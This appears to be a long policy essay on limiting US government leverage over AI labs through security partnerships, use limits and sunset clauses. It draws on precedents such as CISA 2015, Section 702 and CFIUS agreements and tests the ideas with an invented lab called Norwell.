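Because all these cases concern speech, they offer little help against a demand to dismiss an engineer or turn away an investor, unless officials were retaliating for something the company or the engineer had said. The Court has a broader test for building permits, which requires that a demand for land or money relate to the harm the building would cause and be roughly proportional to it. A similar test would suit security help well, but courts have developed this one for property owners, not for companies that want briefings or contracts.

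### Proving pressure that left no record

Anthropic could quote officials' social media posts when it sued the Pentagon. A lab that gave in after a phone call would have a much harder time. It would need to show four things:

1. The request affected something the Constitution protects, such as publishing research.
2. A reasonable company would have heard a threat, given the official's words and powers.
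3. The threat caused the lab to act, or would have caused harm if it refused.
4. A court could still do something about it, for example because the pressure was continuing.

The third point defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing to sue, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. A lab would know its own motives better than those users could know the platforms', but its public statements might be used against it. If it had announced that it was delaying a model for safety reasons, a judge would ask why it now blamed the government for the delay.

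The simplest remedy is to make a record at the time. After a call, a lab could write to the official to confirm its understanding of the request, and ask what law it was based on and what would happen if the lab refused. If the official meant only to offer advice, they could easily say so. A refusal to answer would be useful evidence for the lab, though the official might also be irritated and become less helpful.

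Classified requests are harder to record. The few employees who hear one may be unable to describe it to their own board or to a lawyer without a security clearance. If the lab sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

In 1991, the Navy canceled a $4.8 billion stealth aircraft contract with two companies, saying they had defaulted. The companies replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that neither side could prove its case without exposing secrets, so it did not order either to pay the other. An AI lab in the same position would have to bear any losses it had already suffered.

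A formal order, even a secret one, is easier to fight than an informal request. In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey a classified demand for foreign users' communications and took the dispute to the special court that oversees intelligence surveillance, where the government sought a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, and its identity stayed secret for several years. But it had a document to challenge and judges who could read the secret evidence, while the labs that reportedly paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request may have had neither.

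### Inspectors, Congress and cleared outsiders

A lab that can't sue might still complain to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read classified files and report to Congress. Most large agencies have one. Inspectors general can investigate unfair treatment without proving that it violated anyone's free speech, but they can't order an agency to stop.

The best work by inspectors general in this area concerned the FBI's emergency letters to telephone companies. Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit a related kind of demand for records, and the audit, published in 2007, exposed more than 700 of the letters. Many had been sent when there was no emergency. The audit was thorough but late, because the FBI had been sending the letters since 2003. It might not have happened if Congress hadn't required it.

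The executive branch can also obstruct oversight by inspectors general. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit that involves intelligence or other sensitive subjects, although Congress is then notified. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress advance notice and reasons, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

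Reports to Congress can also fail as a check because the members who receive them may be unable to use them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House told a few congressional leaders about an NSA program that intercepted communications without warrants. The leaders couldn't discuss it with their staff. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the program without advice. The program continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than two years later. A senator briefed on an unreleased AI model would need technical advice at least as much.

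Independent reviewers with clearances can supply that expertise. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal agency, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of the board also thought the program had no adequate legal basis. Congress ended the program the following year.

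The board began that review only after Edward Snowden leaked the program's existence in 2013. The board is also easy to disable. In January 2025 the president removed three members, which left too few to conduct most of its official business. Reviewers of security partnerships with AI labs would be more reliable if they had fixed terms, their own technical staff, and an automatic right to see every agreement, so that they could start a review without first hearing about a problem.

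### RAND's options for AI security

These limits would be easier to apply if lawmakers built them into a security program from the start. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examines seven American security programs in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI labs. The study describes four governance options but doesn't choose between them.

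| Option | Who takes part | Security, in RAND's judgment | What happens to a lab that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | All developers of high-risk models, with lighter duties for others | High | Deadlines to fix problems, then fines, public naming or a halt to training or deployment |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | It can lose its authorization |
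| Industry certification | Developers that join | Medium-low | It can lose its certificate, and the public finds out |
| Voluntary collaboration | Any lab that wants help | Low | No formal penalty |

The ratings measure security, and ranking the approaches by government leverage would give a different order. Mandatory standards would give officials the most power, but Congress would define that power, and the rules would go through public comment. A five-member, Senate-confirmed board would oversee major enforcement decisions. Under voluntary collaboration, officials couldn't fine a lab, but they could stop helping it without explaining why.

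The RAND study recommends several ways to improve voluntary help, including making one federal agency the labs' main contact, because companies find the number of agencies confusing. This would save time but make labs more dependent on a single office. Mitch and colleagues suggest that CISA or the NSA might handle intelligence better than CAISI. CISA would be the safer choice for a lab worried about leverage because, unlike the NSA, it doesn't break codes, and it already runs the infrastructure information program.

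The study also addresses labs' fear that they will face more scrutiny if government testers find a weakness. It recommends that both sides agree beforehand on what the testers may do and who will see the results. They could start with an exercise in which the lab's own security staff watch the testers work. Under the mandatory option, though, testers from the NSA or CISA would report their results to the regulator, which gives up the separation that the British and aviation programs rely on. Reporting to the regulator makes sense if the goal is to enforce a standard, but a lab would have less reason to show the testers anything they hadn't found themselves.

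One of the study's ideas for screening employees would leave more power with the lab. The government would check people, including foreigners, for ties to foreign intelligence services and tell the lab what it found. It would not grant or refuse a clearance, and the lab would decide whether to hire them. Congress would have to authorize these checks. In a second version, the government would tell the lab only whether a person passed or failed, which would protect intelligence sources but make mistakes almost impossible to contest.

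RAND's proposals are mainly about improving security, and no federal law specifically limits what agencies can ask of AI companies in return for security help. The closest idea in Congress is an online speech bill that Senator Ted Cruz said in October 2025 he would introduce, which would let people sue federal officials who pressed technology companies to censor them. A law like that could help if officials pressed a lab to change what its model says, but not if they wanted to influence who invests in the lab. Agencies could also set real limits on how they use their access in the confidentiality terms for the 2026 model reviews, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

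### When a limit would hide a danger

A strict limit on how officials may use what they learn through security access could prevent them from acting on a serious danger. For example, a CISA team testing a lab's defenses might find that the lab's new model can shut down water systems and that the lab plans to release it anyway. The limit could stop the team from telling the only agency with the power to intervene.

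Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, rules restricted what FBI intelligence staff could share with criminal investigators, to keep prosecutors from using intelligence surveillance as a shortcut. In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member, was in the United States. A criminal investigator asked to join the search, and headquarters refused. Al-Mihdhar helped hijack an airliner two weeks later. The 9/11 Commission found that the staff had thought the rules were stricter than they were. A limit on sharing can therefore do more harm than its terms require, because cautious officials also withhold information they are allowed to share.

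The older programs deal with this through exceptions, such as the ones for crimes. An official who uses CISA's exception for crimes must notify the program's manager in writing at the same time. CISA can also use protected information to warn other companies or the public, as long as it conceals the source.

A rule for AI labs could allow one more exception, for a serious and imminent danger to the public. An official who used it would have to put the reason in writing, send it to the lab and an inspector general, and take only the steps the danger required. This would let the CISA team report the water system problem but wouldn't let anyone use the finding to renegotiate the lab's military contract. Officials might still exaggerate a danger, as Anthropic believed they did in June 2026, but someone else could check their written account.

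## End dates for security powers and agreements

Government conditions that a lab accepts during an emergency may still bind it years later, when the emergency is over and different officials are in charge. Lawmakers and negotiators try to prevent this with sunset clauses, which end a power or agreement on a set date unless someone renews it. A sunset clause ended companies' legal protection overnight in 2025. Another ended a surveillance law in 2026, though the surveillance conducted under that law continued.

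### Forms of end date

End dates differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Form | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a statute | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | The law stops applying to anything new |
| Fixed contract term | The five-year agreements that foreign-owned defense contractors sign | The agreement ends, but the contractor needs another one to keep its clearance |
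| Completed tasks | A promise to move customer data to American servers | The duty ends once the company has done the work |
| Periodic renewal with findings | Secrecy orders on patent applications | The order lapses within a year unless an agency finds that the national interest still requires it |
| Reopening clause | The 2006 agreement on the merger of Alcatel and Lucent | The deal stays approved, but officials can come back to it |

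Unlike an end date, a reopening clause lets the government extend its leverage by revisiting a deal it has already approved. In 2006 the French telecommunications company Alcatel merged with Lucent, an American company whose research arm, Bell Labs, did sensitive work for the government. President George W. Bush allowed the merger after the companies accepted limits on Alcatel's access to that work. Their agreement also let CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, reopen the case and overturn its approval if it believed the companies had materially failed to comply.

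Until then, companies had treated the committee's approval as final, and business groups objected to the clause. In 2007 Congress enacted a narrower version that applied only to intentional, material breaches that no other remedy could fix. Congress dropped the word "intentional" in 2018.

Reopening a deal is a reasonable penalty when a company breaks its terms, but it is harder to defend when the company has complied. Under the Commerce Department's letter ending the June 2026 controls on Anthropic, officials can restore the controls if circumstances change, even if the company has complied.

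### The 2025 policy on investment conditions

In his America First Investment Policy memorandum of February 21, 2025, President Trump promised that the government would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. He generally favored agreements made up of concrete actions that companies could complete within a specific time, with conditions ending once they had done so.

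CFIUS was then monitoring roughly 240 agreements and sets of conditions, many with no end date. A company bound by one may pay for outside auditors and a security officer long after everyone involved in the deal has left. The memorandum gave officials instructions for writing future agreements but didn't cancel the existing ones.

Ending an agreement once a company completes set tasks suits some risks much better than others. A lab can finish selling a foreign subsidiary or moving its servers. But if the worry is that a foreign shareholder might get access to the model weights, the lab has to block that access for as long as the shareholder owns the shares. If the agreement ended after a fixed list of tasks, that risk would remain. Despite the policy, the administration has also written open-ended terms, such as the golden share in U.S. Steel.

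### The 2015 information sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act combined most of what a lab might want from a security partnership: voluntary cooperation, legal protection, a use limit and an end date. People often call it CISA 2015, which leads to confusion with the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists its main terms:

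- Companies may share signs of an attack, such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique, with each other and with the government. Nobody has to.
- Agencies must have procedures for passing on their own warnings, including classified ones.
- Companies get protection from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information in the way the law allows.
- Anyone sharing information must remove personal details first, and agencies can't release it under disclosure laws.

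Under the text on govinfo, no federal, state, tribal or local government may use the shared warnings to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. However, the part of the text on Justia allows regulators with specific powers to prevent cyber threats to use the information to help write their rules. An AI security regulator could therefore draw on a lab's report when drafting a standard, but couldn't fine the lab based on it. Prosecutors can also use shared information in certain criminal cases, including espionage and theft of trade secrets.

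The law addresses leverage directly in one provision, which gives agencies no authority to withhold warnings from a company because it won't share its own, or to make a contract or grant depend on such sharing. The law doesn't mention other demands, such as that a company drop an investor or delay a model.

Congress set CISA 2015 to expire after ten years. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down, and Congress revived it on November 12 in the bill that ended the shutdown. That extension lasted until January 30, 2026. After a second, very short lapse, a spending law signed on February 3 renewed it until September 30, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes that renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. Another stopgap bill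 moved the date to December 11, 2026. The House passed that bill 370–48, according to Edwards's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* (2026).

Few members of Congress oppose the law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, calls him "the impediment". Paul's amendment is also meant to limit government leverage over companies, so a dispute over one safeguard is delaying the long renewal of another.

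In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law into the annual defense bill, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. Only the House version of the bill included the renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

The lapses seem to have done less damage than people feared. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might share less and that the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from starting to share.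 His members already had lawyers, contracts and habits, so they were the least likely to stop. A young lab without any of these might well have waited.

A retroactive renewal can't fully undo the effects of a lapse, because a company deciding in October 2025 whether to report an attack could not know that Congress would protect it four months later. The company could still use the older infrastructure information program, which has no end date, but only if its information qualified. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and reconsider how they shared information.

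Repeated short extensions have also left the law out of date, with no mention of AI. Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to report, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks, which use a model's answers to copy it. He suggests renewing the current law for a few years to give lawmakers time to make that change.

### The chemical security program

A longer lapse, that of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, shows what happens when companies lose a government service they can't replace. The standards took effect in 2007 and covered about 3,200 sites with chemicals that terrorists might steal or blow up. Site owners had to report their stocks and write security plans. The federal agency CISA inspected the sites and checked people with access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watch list.

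On July 25, 2023, the House voted 409–1 to extend the program. Senator Paul objected to passing the bill quickly in the Senate, and the program's authority ended on July 28. Two years later, Congress still hadn't restored it.

CISA had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third found at least one security gap. It could no longer make owners report chemicals, so it couldn't reliably tell which new sites were dangerous. It had also been vetting around 9,000 names a month. Owners could still check whether an applicant had a criminal record, but they couldn't search the watch list themselves.

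Nobody has connected an attack to the lapse, and many owners probably kept their fences, cameras and guards. CISA continued to offer voluntary advice. Similarly, an AI lab whose agreement with an intelligence agency ran out could keep its locked rooms, but it would lose the agency's warnings about employees approached by foreign intelligence services.

### Section 702's renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between these targets and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Congress set an end date when it passed the section in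 2008 and has set a new one at each renewal.

| Date | New term | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Five years | None of substance |
| January 2018 | Six years | Court-reviewed rules for searches; limits on FBI searches; advance notice to Congress before agencies collect messages that only mention a target |
| December 2023 | Four months | None; part of the annual defense bill |
| April 2024 | Two years | Supervisors or lawyers must approve FBI searches for Americans; a complete ban on collecting messages that only mention a target; more companies and subjects covered |
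| April 2026 | Ten days, then until June 12 | Short extensions while talks continued |

The 2024 renewal made the most changes, 56 in all. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the FBI's deputy director must now usually approve searches for politicians and journalists. But the act also widened the government's power by adding drug trafficking to the subjects of surveillance and extending the duty to cooperate to businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that the real target of this extension was data centers. The duty could plausibly apply to a company that runs computing clusters for AI.

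By the government's count, FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, says the 2024 act had a dramatic effect. Critics point out that the FBI had already adopted many of the changes on its own, and that the count excludes searches made with one filtering tool. More than half of the fall came in 2023, before the act passed, so the act cannot have caused all of it. The FBI may have been reacting partly to the approaching deadline.

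In 2026, the House rejected both an unchanged 18-month extension of Section 702 and a five-year extension with some changes, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a political ally who had been a housing finance official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Democratic support for the law collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The end date let lawmakers consider who would be using the power when they decided whether to renew it. Another extension failed in the House on June 11, and Section 702 expired the next day.

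The surveillance continued under rules that a special court approves for up to a year at a time and had approved in March. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders to companies last until their own expiry dates, the companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still punish a company that refuses to comply. Congress had used similar wording in a temporary surveillance law that expired in February 2008, and the court ruled that year that orders issued under that law remained binding. Agencies can therefore continue the surveillance until March 17, 2027.

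After that, without a new law, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. They couldn't realistically obtain hundreds of thousands of orders. Michigan Public reported that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, so the loss would be serious.

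In November 2026 senior officials asked Congress to restore Section 702, a surveillance law, and supporters hoped to add it to the defense bill. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who favors renewal, said he had told administration officials to act before Democrats took over both chambers, because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Twenty-seven civil liberties groups objected to attaching the law to a bill that members feel they must pass, according to Starks (2026), *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*. Congress hadn't settled the question by November 18.

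### What an end date can and can't do

When the information sharing law expired, companies kept its protection for information they had already shared, under a clause published on govinfo, but immediately lost it for anything new. The government, by contrast, kept its power to compel companies for nine months after Section 702 expired. There was a good reason for this, since ending surveillance abruptly could leave agencies unable to detect an attack. But Congress could have given companies that volunteer information a similar transition period, and it didn't.

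Expiry is also a weak check when officials can use another power instead. The Export Administration Act, the main law behind American export controls, expired in 2001. Presidents kept its regulations in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and using sanctions law. In 2018 Congress replaced it with a permanent act, which the Commerce Department later cited as one of its two grounds against Anthropic. Six days before Section 702 expired, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to plan other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

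Renewal can become a formality. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. The law also requires Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end each emergency, but for most of that time Congress did not do so.

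The annual court review of Section 702 has worked better. In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to the uncounted filter searches and held that they must follow the same rules as other searches for Americans. The administration planned to appeal. The judges could see classified records and withhold approval, whereas a president can renew an emergency on his own. The comparison suggests that having to convince someone outside the agency matters more than how often a power comes up for renewal.

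An end date can even create leverage. A lab that relies on an agency's warnings will worry about losing them as its agreement runs out, and an official could hint that renewal would go more smoothly if the lab delayed a model. Very short terms make this worse. For most of 2025, TikTok depended on the president repeatedly postponing enforcement of its US ban. A longer term gives a company more certainty but also keeps a bad condition in place for longer.

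### A two-year agreement

Norwell, an invented American lab, wants help protecting its model weights from foreign spies. In January 2026 it signs an agreement with CISA on these terms:

1. Purposes: CISA will help prevent theft of Norwell's weights, identify foreign spies among its staff and test its defenses. The agreement covers nothing else.
2. Use limit: CISA may use what it learns only for those purposes. It can report a crime or an imminent danger to the public, but must explain its reasons in writing to Norwell and an inspector general.
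3. Staff: CISA can approve or reject the 40 people on the protected project. It has no say over hiring anywhere else in the company.
4. Term and renewal: the agreement ends after two years. To renew it, CISA must state in writing what threat remains, what its help has achieved and why each condition is still necessary. Norwell must also agree. If CISA decides not to renew, it has to give written reasons for that too.
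5. Exit: either side can leave with 90 days' notice. After the agreement ends for any reason, CISA passes on urgent warnings for another 90 days. Each side returns or destroys the other's information, and the use limit continues to apply to anything an official remembers.

CISA would have to send Norwell its findings six months before the end date, in July 2027. If CISA wrote only that "the threat environment remains serious", Norwell could ask which threat it meant and which of the 40 posts it concerned. Norwell would also have time to hire its own investigators if CISA planned to leave. If both sides forgot the deadline, the 90 days of warnings would keep Norwell from losing everything at once, the way the chemical plants lost their watch list checks.

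Under these terms, CISA might be unable to act against a foreign spy working outside the protected project, even if he was friendly with people inside it. Norwell could also accept two years of help and leave just as CISA was beginning to understand its systems. An agency might therefore reasonably ask for a longer first term, or for the right to propose adding people to the protected group when it had evidence about them.

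The agreement would prevent some kinds of pressure. CISA couldn't cite it to demand that Norwell fire a researcher on another team, or use a weakness it found to push the company into a military contract. If an official tried, Norwell could point to the text and complain to the inspector general. But this assumes the agency cares about keeping its written promises.

### Testing the agreement against 2026

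Suppose that on June 12, 2026, Norwell had received the export control letter that Anthropic received. Its five-month-old agreement wouldn't have stopped the order, because the Commerce Department hadn't signed the agreement and its power came from a statute. The order would also have kept foreign researchers away from Norwell's own models, although CISA had promised not to interfere with hiring.

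Getting the whole government to sign would have made little difference. American courts don't read a contract as giving up the government's power to make or enforce law unless it does so in unmistakable terms. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its promise, but the new law stayed in force. At best, Norwell, whose models were offline in June, might have won money years later.

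The use limit wouldn't have helped either. The report about Anthropic's safeguards came from Amazon, so officials didn't need anything they had learned through a security partnership. If CISA's own testers had found the gap, they could probably have told Commerce under the exception for imminent danger. Norwell would at least have received written reasons, which Anthropic said the government never gave it.

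The list of purposes might have helped a little when the two sides negotiated an end to the controls. Norwell could have refused to put promises about computing power for government research into its CISA agreement, because those promises had nothing to do with theft. Commerce could still have asked for them in a separate letter with no end date, and a lab whose main product was offline would have been under great pressure to accept.

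The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research was different because no report mentioned a legal order. Norwell was free to refuse without a contract. The agreement would have given it a polite reason to refuse, since steering research wasn't among the listed purposes, but the lab would still have had its other reasons to agree.

Norwell would have been in a stronger position if its partner had been the NSA itself. Norwell could have insisted on treating the pause as an amendment, with a stated purpose and an end date no later than January 2028. The NSA would then have needed written findings to extend the pause, and Norwell's cryptographers would have known when they might return to work. But no exit clause would have allowed them to publish classified information they had received during the pause.

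Congress would have to change the statutes to put an end date on these powers. It could, for instance, make an export control letter to an AI company expire after 60 days unless Commerce published its findings and applied the same technical threshold to every lab. A 60-day limit wouldn't have brought Anthropic's models back any sooner, because Commerce lifted its order after 18 days. To affect what happened after the order was lifted, the law would also have to put an end date on any promises the company made to get it lifted.
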